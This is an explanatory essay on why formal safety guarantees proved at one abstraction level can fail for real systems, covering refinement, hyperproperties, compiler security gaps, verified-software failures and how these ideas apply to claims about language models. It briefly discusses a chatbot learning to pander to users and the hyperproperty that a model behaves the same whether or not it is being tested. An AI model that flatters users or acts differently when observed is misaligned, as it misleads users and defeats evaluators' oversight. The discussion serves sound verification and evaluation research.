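# How far safety guarantees stated at one abstraction level hold for deployed AI

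## What a guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system has a certain property, given stated assumptions and a stated description of the system. Computer scientists have made such claims about programs for more than half a century, and they now support some claims about large programs with machine-checked proofs. AI developers make similar claims, though rarely with a proof. They claim, for example, that a chatbot will refuse to help with a weapon, that an agent cannot get out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), or that a model no longer has some piece of dangerous knowledge. Each claim is about a description of the system, such as a transcript of text or a set of equations. The system people use also has details that the description leaves out, and the guarantee may not hold when those details are included.

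An abstraction level is a way of describing a system that keeps some details and leaves out others. A program's source code, for example, specifies the order of the calculations but not the voltages on the chip, while a circuit diagram does roughly the reverse. Leaving details out is necessary because nobody could reason about a computer in full physical detail, but it limits what a guarantee stated at that level can cover.

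A specification states precisely what a system must do, and the implementation is the program or device meant to do it. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a machine-checked proof, that the system as described meets its specification. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input the description allows. But a proof helps only with verification. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification from validation, which means checking that the specification is the one people need.

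### The general form

Guarantees of this kind share one form:

> If assumptions A hold, and the system behaves as model M describes, then property P holds.

"Model" here means a formal description, not an AI model. The proof shows that, under A, every run M allows has P. Applying this result to a deployed system requires a further premise, that every run of the real system is among the runs M allows, and no proof about M can establish that premise. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish a proof, which is deductive and concerns the model, from a claim that a real system is secure, which is inductive and rests on observation. No observation can refute a sound proof, so the proof remains valid even after a successful attack on the real system.

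So the conclusion can be false in practice even when the proof is correct. P may not be what people wanted, M may omit something that matters, or A may be false. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They leave much the same questions to human reviewers, who check whether the formal specification is right, whether the properties are the right ones for this code, and what the result assumes without proof.

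### A sorting program

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. A verifier will certify the program for every possible input. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that a verifier cannot catch such a mistake because it is given the specification but not the English request behind it.

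The obvious fix is to require that the output have the same members as the input. *Case Study*, a tutorial for the verification language F\*, does this and notes that the result is still weak. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a program may return 1, 3 and pass, because both lists have the same members. A full fix requires the output to contain each value exactly as many times as the input does. For lists of whole numbers, the ordering and counting conditions together allow exactly one output for each input.

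The specification relates an input list to an output list but sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the sorted one still meets it. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the worst case takes about 77 years. The specification also doesn't restrict what the program leaves in memory. If the list holds salaries and the program leaves a working copy behind, the next program to receive that memory might be able to read it. An outsider who times the program might also learn how nearly sorted the salaries already were. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel, meaning a route by which information escapes through something the model omits.

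The proof also assumes, among other things, that nothing else changes the list while the program is sorting it. If a second program writes to the list halfway through, the output can be in the wrong order even though the proof is correct.

Weak specifications are fairly common in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. These percentages are rough because they looked at only five outputs for each language and data source. In a case that *VeriContest* (2026) describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write both the specification and the program for finding the first and last position of a number in a sorted list.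 The program passed verification and all its functional tests, but the model's specification required only that the answer have two entries. The program may well have been right, but the proof showed only that its answer had the right length.

Amster and colleagues built a check for this problem. One language model translates the formal specification back into English without access to the original request, and a second compares this translation with the request. On 3,234 pairs of request and specification, the check scored between 87.9 and 93.1, depending on the formal language, where 100 would mean accepting every faithful specification and rejecting every defective one. A single model given both the request and the specification scored 79.6 to 84.0. This is a useful gain, but the check still relies on a model's fallible judgement and cannot prove that P was the right choice.

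Experts can knowingly prove a theorem that has the same gap as the sorting example. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system. They proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or an error from a permitted list. The theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a machine that stayed blank forever would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point to an ordinary run in an emulator to show that output does appear.

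For AI systems, the first kind of failure often involves no formal specification. Developers train a chatbot to give replies that users approve of, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* notes that the chatbot can learn to pander to users' opinions. A chatbot that does this meets the target its developers set without doing what they intended.

### What a proof takes on trust

The trusted computing base is everything a proof relies on without proving it: the specification, the tools, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. It also includes the wording of the theorem because, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proofs, explains, a misstated theorem passes the proof checker while establishing nothing. The verification boundary separates code that a proof covers from code that people trust without one.

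Engineers choose which parts of a system their proofs cover. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes software for a small signing device. The proofs cover the application's logic but not the compiler, the virtual machine that runs the program, or the code that accesses the hardware, which must be trusted without proof. The designers chose this boundary so that a growing application adds to the proved part, and the trusted part changes only when someone adds a new primitive, such as a hardware action.

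The best-known published list of such assumptions is *What the Proofs Assume*, for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another). The seL4 team assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that no device with direct access to memory misbehaves. On some processors, an automatic check extends the proof from the C source to the compiled program, so the team doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct.

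Other teams have made different choices about what to prove and what to trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich start from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so their proof covers the assembly and start-up code and does not require trust in the tools that built the kernel. It does depend on a very detailed model of the processor, the one adopted by the standards body for RISC-V chips, and they found a bug in that model during their work. Ho and colleagues work from source code in the language Rust. They trust the Rust compiler, two tools that translate the code into a form the proof checker accepts, and their own transcription of the chip makers' manuals. They do not have to trust the proofs, many of which AI agents wrote, because the checker verifies every step. Their theorems do not cover timing leaks, which the SymCrypt developers look for by testing the compiled program. All three pieces of software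 can fairly be described as verified, but each guarantee depends on a different set of assumptions.

A short list of assumptions is useful to reviewers. Murray and van Oorschot quote Klein's 2009 account of the seL4 proof, which described the gain as taking 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" so that reviewers can concentrate on what remains. Murray and van Oorschot also sort assumptions by who can do something about them. An operator controls some of them. For example, seL4's proof about information flow holds only when the delivery of device interrupts is switched off, so an operator who needs interrupts cannot rely on that proof. Other assumptions concern what an attacker can do, or facts about the world, such as whether hardware performs to its specification.

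The line between a false assumption and an omission from the model is blurry. Formal models usually treat a memory cell as changing only when a program writes to it, but in a Rowhammer attack, repeated access to some cells flips bits in cells nearby. Murray and van Oorschot treat this as an unstated assumption, though it could also be called an incomplete model. In practice, it matters whether the assumption is written down, because people can't check an assumption they don't know they are making. The operator of an seL4 system, for example, can read that devices with direct memory access are a danger and either leave them out or verify their drivers.

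Proofs about AI agents depend on the same step. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs that a set of rules will govern whatever an agent program does, provided that the software running the agent implements the formal model faithfully. To check this, the project compared a formal account of part of the software with the software itself on more than 70,000 random sequences of instructions and found no disagreement. These tests are good evidence that the proofs apply to the running software, but they cover only the sequences tried, while the proofs cover all agent programs.

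### Four rungs, and the levels of a language model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, arranges these ideas as a ladder in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. From top to bottom, the rungs are properties, which should always or never be true; the specification, which describes what the system does; the implementation, which does it; and reality. There is a gap between each rung and the next. For the sorting program, "no salary goes missing" is a property, the ordering and counting conditions are the specification, the code is the implementation, and reality is a particular laptop with a particular memory chip. Verification closes the gap between specification and implementation. The empty list was a failure between properties and specification, and Rowhammer is a failure between implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification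 but objects to overstated claims about it, especially in proposals to prove things about the physical world.

An AI system's implementation is awkward to work with because no person wrote most of it. A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights, which number many billions in a large model and stay fixed while people use it. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they change with every word. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are numbered fragments, often a word or part of a word.

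Computers store numbers to limited precision. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory and time. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so most weights change slightly when a developer quantises the model.

The report also distinguishes a model from a system, which adds components such as input and output filters and software that lets the model use tools. People can therefore describe a deployed language model at many levels, and they make safety claims at all of them.

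| Level | What a description at this level contains | Typical safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | What people want from the system, in ordinary language | It helps its users and does no serious harm |
| Text | Requests and replies as a reader sees them | It refused the dangerous requests in a test |
| Tokens | The numbered fragments the model reads and produces | It will not produce certain sequences |
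| Internal activations | The numbers computed for one input | A detector can pick up deception or a forbidden topic |
| Weights | The fixed numbers that training produced | The model no longer has some piece of knowledge |
| Number format | How many bits hold each number, and how rounding works | The quantised copy behaves like the original |
| Compiled code | The instructions that processors carry out | The program computes what the network's equations prescribe |
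| Chip | Circuits, memory cells, timing and heat | The hardware calculates correctly and keeps customers' data apart |
| Surrounding network | Servers, accounts, tools and connections | An agent cannot reach anything outside its sandbox |

The rows are not strictly ordered from high to low, since the surrounding network sits beside the chip more than beneath it, and a filter may work on text or on tokens. Most of the rows describe the same machine at the same moment, but a claim in one row is evidence about another only if something connects them. Suppose a tester reads ten thousand replies from a model stored at 16 bits and finds nothing dangerous, and the company then serves its customers a 4-bit copy. The finding is still true of the replies in the test, but every customer is using a model with different weights.

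## Which properties survive translation to a lower level

Engineers usually write a specification, then a program that meets it, and then compile the program into instructions for a particular processor. Each step settles choices that the earlier description left open. A step is called a refinement if the new, more detailed description allows only behaviours that the earlier one allowed. For example, a specification might let an operating system run waiting tasks in any order, and a refinement might always run the oldest task first. Some guarantees survive every refinement automatically, but guarantees of secrecy often don't.

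### Properties of single runs

A trace is the record of one run, and a system can be modelled as the set of all its possible traces. A trace property is one that a reviewer can check on each run separately. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A reviewer could check each run in turn and reject any that break the rule.

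Mathematically, a trace property P is the set of runs that obey it, and a system A satisfies P when all of A's runs belong to that set. If C refines A, two lines show that C satisfies P as well:

All runs of A satisfy P, and all runs of C are runs of A, so all runs of C satisfy P.

The argument works for any trace property, so an engineer can prove the property once, for the simplest description, and then check only that each translation step adds no new runs.

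### Properties of whole systems

Secrecy doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose a system prints 1 while a secret bit in its memory is also 1. Nobody can tell from that run alone whether the system leaked the secret or printed 1 by coincidence, because the answer depends on what the system would have printed if the secret had been 0.

A property that people can judge only by comparing runs is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider formally define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are allowed, while a trace property specifies only which runs are. Trace properties are a special case under this definition. Clarkson and Schneider's main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an unprivileged observer sees. Limits on averages are also hyperproperties. For example, a system whose mean response time over all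 runs must stay below one second may have some very slow runs if the others are fast enough.

A small example shows how refinement can break secrecy. A system holds a secret bit and prints one bit. Its specification allows it to print 0, 1 or the secret. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. Suppose a programmer then implements the specification by always printing the secret. The specification allows every run of the new system, so this is a legitimate refinement and every trace property carries over, but anyone who sees the output now knows the secret.

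In *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers (Part II)*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2013) call this the refinement paradox and trace it to Jacob (1988) and McLean (1994).

### Which hyperproperties refinement preserves

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset-closed if, whenever a set of runs has it, every subset does too. Refinement can remove runs but never adds any, so it always preserves subset-closed hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are the only hyperproperties it always preserves.

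Observational determinism is a subset-closed form of secrecy. It requires that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike. Removing a run cannot create a mismatched pair, so refinement preserves the property. Refinement also preserves all other safety hyperproperties, which are those whose violation shows up in finitely many partial runs and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. Any offending runs in the refined system must also have been in the original, so the original would have violated the property too.

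Refinement can break generalised noninterference, a looser form of secrecy. This property requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of the first with what the outsider saw in the second. The outsider then can't rule out any secret inputs, because some run with those inputs would look the same. But a refinement may remove that third run. A refinement can also raise the mean response time by removing fast runs.

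A designer can avoid the paradox by requiring observational determinism, a stricter property, from the start. The secret-bit specification fails this requirement even before refinement, because two runs that begin alike can print different bits. However, observational determinism also forbids harmless randomness in what outsiders see. Van der Meyden and Zhang found a similar pattern in systems where a scheduler decides who acts next. For two of the three families of secrecy definitions they examined, the only versions that survived refinement of the scheduler were those that required secrecy even from an outsider who knew the exact schedule.

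Strict properties of this kind can also be easier to prove. When two runs are enough to show a violation, a verifier can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and prove an ordinary safety property of the pair.

### What the mapping between levels discards

We have so far assumed that both descriptions use the same vocabulary, but a sorting program's source code works with lists while the processor works with registers and memory addresses. To compare them, a verifier needs an interpretation function, which maps each low-level run to the high-level run it represents. The low-level system satisfies P under this interpretation if all the mapped runs satisfy P.

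For the sorting program, the function might map thousands of processor steps to just the input and output lists, discarding the running time and any copy of the salaries left in memory. Two low-level runs that differ only in these respects map to the same high-level run, so any theorem about high-level runs applies equally to both.

This also limits trace properties. After translation, the rule against writing to the network after reading a file covers only the events that the function maps to network writes. If data leaves the machine through an event that the function discards, the theorem still holds.

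### The correctness-security gap

Compilers provide the clearest evidence that such omissions matter. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) studies optimisations that preserve what a program computes but break a security guarantee in its source code. In its first example, a function reads a cryptographic key, uses it, and then sets the variable holding it to zero so that the key does not stay in memory. The program never reads the variable again. A standard optimisation called dead store elimination deletes assignments whose values the program never uses, so it deletes the line that wipes the key.

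Researchers had proved this optimisation correct, and the proof has no mistakes. It models the program's state as its variables, pending function calls and allocated memory. In this model, a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns, so a key left behind is not part of any state. In the machine, the key's bytes remain in memory until something overwrites them, and an attacker who finds a flaw elsewhere in the program may be able to read them.

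Timing can change in the same way. A programmer may give two branches equal amounts of work so that an outsider can't tell from the running time which one ran. The optimiser may then remove a repeated calculation from one branch, which makes the running times differ. D'Silva and colleagues don't call these compilers buggy, since nobody designed them to meet the criteria they fail. They argue that correctness always depends on what an observer can see, and that the usual proofs leave this assumption unstated. They propose proofs that use more detailed models of the machine.

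In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for security bugs of this sort in practice. They counted a bug only if the code was secure without optimisation and the compiler had broken no rule of the language. From more than 10,000 bug reports for the compilers GCC and Clang, and nearly a million records of changes to the Linux kernel, they selected 4,827 cases to read by hand. After about 1,500 hours of work, they had found 122 bugs of 48 kinds. About half could cause crashes and a fifth could leak information.

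Only 27 of the 122 bugs involved something that the language's rules leave out, as in the example of the key. Of these, 21 involved sensitive data that outlived its purpose or ended up in the wrong part of memory, five involved timing, and one involved processors running instructions ahead of time. The other 95 came from assumptions that the compiler made and the programmer did not share. Most often, the compiler assumed that the program contained no undefined behaviour, meaning operations to which the C standard gives no meaning. Suppose a programmer checks for overflow by testing whether adding 10 to a signed number makes it smaller. The standard leaves overflow of signed numbers undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the check. In these 95 cases assumption A was false, whereas in the example of the key the model M was incomplete.

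The true share of omissions may be higher than 27 in 122. They account for 25 of the 54 bugs from the Linux records but only 2 of the 68 from the compilers' bug trackers, probably because users know that compiler developers don't regard them as bugs and so rarely report them. The counts are also weak evidence of how common such bugs are overall, since Xu and colleagues searched by keyword and covered only C.

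Programmers can't easily solve the problem by being careful. Linux developers replaced one key-wiping call with a version that the compiler was supposed to leave alone, but later had to patch it twice, once for each compiler. In a survey of 62 C programmers, only 42% knew about security bugs that arise from undefined behaviour in this way. Switching off optimisation prevented or caught 68% of the reproduced bugs with GCC and 80% with Clang, but made programs take roughly three times as long to run.

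### Compilers that preserve more than correctness

Researchers in secure compilation decide which security properties matter and prove that the compiler preserves them. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) sets out a range of possible goals. It starts from the fact that ordinary compiler correctness is equivalent to preserving every trace property of a complete program. But programs rarely run alone. Someone may prove that a cryptographic library never leaks a server's private key and then link it into a web server with millions of lines of older code, where a memory error could let an attacker read the key directly. Abate and colleagues therefore ask which properties still hold when the surrounding low-level code is hostile.

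Their criteria fall into three groups. Preserving trace properties requires the compiled program and its environment to stop hostile code from corrupting the program's data. Preserving hyperproperties also requires hiding that data. The most demanding criteria preserve relations between different programs, such as two programs being indistinguishable, and also require hiding the program's code.

Even a guarantee that a compiler preserves every trace property gives no assurance of secrecy. To prove that a compiler preserves trace properties, it is enough to show that for each run an attacker can cause in the compiled program, some source-level attacker could have caused the same run. Suppose a low-level attacker reads the secret number 7 and prints it. A source-level attacker who cannot read the secret might print 7 by a lucky guess, so this run meets the condition. For noninterference, a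 single source-level attacker must match two runs, one in which the secret is 7 and another in which it is 8, and the same guess cannot be right in both. Abate and colleagues used this idea to construct a toy compiler that preserves every trace property against hostile code while making private variables readable.

Stronger criteria generally need more protection and make programs slower. Abate and colleagues proved that the strongest one can be met for a simple translation between two small languages. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves the same criterion for compiling programs in F\*, the verification language from the sorting example, including programs that perform input and output. Both results cover only the events that a trace records, which include running time only if someone adds it.

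### Proving that timing stays safe

*Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) takes roughly the approach of adding timing to the trace. Cryptographers defend against timing attacks by writing "constant-time" code, in which secrets affect neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses the program uses. Despite the name, the running time may still vary for other reasons. Barthe and colleagues made the traces record branches and memory addresses, then proved that if two runs of the source program with different secrets leave the same record, so do the corresponding runs of the compiled program.

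The modified compiler is based on CompCert, a C compiler that already had a machine-checked correctness proof, and changes the parts that could introduce leaks. The extra work took about half a person-year and made the formal development 14% larger. On cryptographic test programs, its compiled code ran 1.45% slower on average than code from the original CompCert. Two of its compilation steps still lack the security proof, and it doesn't accept some C features, such as switch statements.

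*Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, reports that mainstream compilers break constant-time code, mainly by introducing branches, while existing verified compilers mostly preserve the constant-time property. It also describes an extension to the compiler for Jasmin, a language for fast cryptography, that overwrites sensitive data before a function returns. Because the compiler does the overwriting itself, dead store elimination does not remove it.

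A proof of constant-time behaviour still depends on the hardware model. In *FreeSBee*, Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) used a modified CompCert to remove branches that depend on secrets from an electronic door opener's software. They then estimated the shortest and longest times its decryption function could take under six processor models. If the two estimates are equal under a model, the function is constant-time in that model.

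| Timing model | Before the change (thousands of cycles) | After the change (thousands of cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor, equal time for all instructions and memory accesses | 64.1 to 105.6 | 200.1 |
| Memory speed depends on the region | 154.4 to 251.7 | 475.2 |
| As above, with an instruction cache | 56.9 to 84.0 | 144.5 to 148.7 |
| Memory speed depends on the region, with a data cache | 142.7 to 335.5 | 452.0 to 556.1 |
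| No memory effects, fixed time for multiplication | 18.9 to 36.2 | 67.3 |
| No memory effects, variable time for multiplication | 18.9 to 38.5 | 63.8 to 69.6 |

After the change, the program is constant-time in three models but not in the other three. Measurements on a real chip still suggested a link between timing and secrets. Ganz and colleagues then changed the source code so that each table lookup touches every part of the table, and a statistical test no longer found a link. This second change increased the running time more than fivefold in the simplest model. The test result is good evidence for the chip they tested, but a different chip might leak in a way that neither the models nor the test covered.

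Processors also guess which branch a program will take and start executing it early, and a wrong guess can leave traces in the cache. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe et al., 2025) extends the approach to this behaviour. Its machine-checked proof covers a small trial compiler with some of the critical steps of the Jasmin compiler.

Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues (2025) proved in *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* that the Jasmin compiler preserves the security of a key-exchange program used in the messaging app Signal. Cryptographers define this security by a game. The attacker receives a public key and can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted. The attacker then sees a new ciphertext and a message that is either its real content or random, and must guess which, without requesting decryption of that ciphertext. The program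 is secure if no realistic attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

This is a hyperproperty, because it concerns probabilities over many runs, and the compiler's earlier correctness proof did not cover it. That proof covered only programs that make no random choices and always finish, but the key-exchange program draws random numbers until it gets suitable ones, so Arranz-Olmos and colleagues had to extend the formal meaning of both the source language and the machine code. The attacker in their game sees only the program's official inputs and outputs, so the theorem does not cover timing or other side channels.

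### Sorting claims about AI systems

The safety claim "the agent never deletes a file without permission" is a trace property, so a reviewer can check it one log at a time, and a single log showing an unauthorised deletion refutes it. If the claim is proved for a description of the agent, it also holds for any implementation that produces only runs the description allows. Neural networks can easily fail to meet that condition. For example, a quantised copy of a model may give replies that the original would not, so it is not automatically a refinement of the original.

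It also matters whose actions a guarantee covers. Abate and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that a whole program never makes a dangerous system call from the weaker guarantee that surrounding code cannot trick one component into making it. Similarly, a developer might show that an agent never issues a deletion command without permission, but another program on the same computer can still delete the files.

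"The model reveals nothing about a customer's records" is a hyperproperty, with the records as the secret input. If a reply contains the customer's four-digit code, the model may have leaked it or guessed it. A tester can tell which by changing the code and asking again.

The secret-bit example also has a close counterpart in language models, which usually pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Suppose a model can answer 0 or 1 whatever the secret bit is, but is slightly more likely to give the true value. Its possible answers are the same for both values of the secret. If the operator then sets the model to always pick the most likely token, it will reveal the secret every time, even though this change is a refinement, because every answer the model gives was already possible.

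A claim that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, like the claim about mean response time, is about a whole collection of runs. If the easy requests are removed, the refusal rate can fall even though the model gives the same reply to every remaining request.

"The model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested" is also a hyperproperty. The secret input is whether a test is under way, and the observer sees the model's actions. A strict version would require identical actions in every matching pair of runs. Refinement preserves this version, but a model that picks tokens at random will usually fail it. Such a model could satisfy a looser version that requires only equal probabilities, but refinement can break that version. Even a thousand faultless test transcripts cannot establish either version without runs outside any test to compare them with.

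## Verified software that failed, and where the faults lay

Researchers have attacked, tested and reread several pieces of verified software after release. In most cases the proofs were sound and the faults lay in something the proofs did not cover, but a few faults were in the specifications or the proofs themselves.

### WPA2 Wi-Fi

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Each side confirms that the other knows a shared secret, and both derive a fresh session key. The laptop then installs the key, which means it starts encrypting its traffic with it. A counter numbers each packet, and the encryption combines this number with the key. Using the same number twice with the same key makes the encryption unsafe.

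In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this design's handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms the identity of both sides, even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other cryptographers proved that the encryption is secure as long as packet numbers never repeat. But the handshake proof did not model when a device installs the key, and installing a key resets the packet counter.

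In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make devices reinstall a key they were already using. Packet numbers then repeated, which let the attacker decrypt traffic and, with some encryption methods, forge it. Vanhoef reports in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant. He also points out that the attacks violate neither part of the handshake theorem, since the attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side in a handshake. The handshake's model M omitted a step that made the encryption proof's assumption A false.

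The cryptographer Matthew Green makes a similar diagnosis in *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on Cryptography Engineering. People had closely studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had studied them together. Green calls for machine-checked proofs of whole protocols, preferably tied to the source code that implements them.

Proving that a program followed the standard exactly would not have prevented the attack, because the standard itself allowed it. The first version gave pseudocode for processing certain messages but did not specify when to process them. A later amendment added a full description of the device's states, and a device that follows this description can be made to reinstall its key. Windows and iOS departed from the standard in a way that happened to protect them from the main variant of the attack. To find the flaw, someone had to state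 a property of the handshake and the encryption together, such as "no packet number is ever used twice with the same key", and try to prove it.

### Three distributed systems

Some services keep copies of their data on several servers so that they can continue when one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, running tests that imitated unreliable networks and disks, and comparing the systems with one another.

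| System | Verified protocol | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The proofs assume that this layer behaves in certain ways, and each of the 11 shim-layer bugs violated those assumptions. Five bugs involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Chapar's proof relied on an algorithm designed for a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but its shim layer sent messages by a method that allows both. As a result, a user could see a reply without being able to see the message it answered. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its state but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash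 between those steps lost data.

The two specification bugs did not harm the programs as they stood. Services like IronFleet's usually guarantee that they will carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of the program, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

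Two of the three faults in IronFleet's verification tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The third was less worrying because it only prevented verification from running.

The proofs had nevertheless achieved their developers' main aim, which was to prevent protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs during a search of more than eight months and found none. When they analysed known bugs in unverified distributed systems, they found many protocol bugs, even in mature systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three, had no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had proved that every message would fit in a network packet, while Verdi's had not, and two of Verdi's bugs involved messages that were too large.

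One of Verdi's crashes is hard to classify in the table. A tool had generated the function that crashed from verified source code. The function builds a list by calling itself once for each entry, and each call takes up some memory. When one server fell very far behind the others, the list grew so long that the function ran out of memory and crashed the server. Fonseca and colleagues assign this bug to the shim layer because the memory limit comes from the software that runs the program. The proof covered which list the function returns but not how much memory it needs, much as the sorting specification set no limit on running time.

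The study covered three prototypes and 16 bugs, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. It may also have missed faults in other trusted components because it concentrated on source code and specifications. Its practical lesson, that testing can target the small parts where bugs occur, is easier to rely on. The bugs occurred in specifications, shim layers and helper tools that typically ran to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

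### CompCert and lean-zip under random testing

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, the verified C compiler from the previous section, with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found faults in CompCert's unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the rest of the compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes. Csmith did find faults in the optimisers of GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers without such proofs, so it could find optimiser bugs. But it compared only the programs' results, so it could not have detected a key left in memory.

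In April 2026, a programmer ran a similar experiment on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes the results. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

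The programmer asked Anthropic's Claude model to look for faults in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs while other tools check for memory errors. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers carried out 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory fault in the verified code, but two faults elsewhere.

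The first fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, causing the program to reserve too little and write past the end of it. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. It reserved memory based on a size stated in the file without checking that size first, and could crash.

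The post likens this outcome to the CompCert result, and the locations of the faults match. But the absence of memory faults is weaker evidence for the proofs, because Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs. The unproved archive reader was also written in Lean, and its own code had no memory-corruption fault either. The experiment therefore can't show how much of lean-zip's safety came from its proofs and how much from Lean.

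The theorem also has two limits that fuzzing for crashes would not reveal. First, a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip's other proofs, which concern the compression format itself, are needed to rule this out. Second, the theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, while an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

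### libcrux and "verification theatre"

The company Cryspen publishes libcrux, a Rust cryptography library that Signal and others use. Its verified parts include much of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standard algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean a gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it actually has.

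Some of the nine had practical consequences. One involved the order in which different processors store bytes, and caused decryption failures in Signal. In another, a counter could overflow to zero, making the program reuse a number that must be unique. The same kind of reuse made WPA2's encryption unsafe. Two more were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, explains that one check used a limit about twice as large as the standard's and could never reject anything. Cryspen fixed both bugs on 4 March 2026. The project had listed 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mainly arithmetic and encoding, but the code that combines them to sign messages and check signatures was among the modules that the build accepted without proof.

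The other four faults were in the specifications and proofs:

- The specification of ML-KEM decompression uses a wrong constant for rounding.
- The specification of ML-KEM encryption leaves out a mathematical transformation, so it adds numbers in two incompatible representations.
- A lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) asserts that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit in a single bit.
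- A specification for ML-DSA defines the product of x and y as x times x.

The first is simple enough to work through. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a programmer adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the remainder. ML-KEM compression divides by 3,329 and so adds 1,664. Decompression from d bits divides by 2ᵈ and should add half of that, but the specification adds 1,664 again. When d is 1 and the stored value is 0, the two versions give:

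> Standard: (0 + 1) / 2, rounded down, is 0.
>
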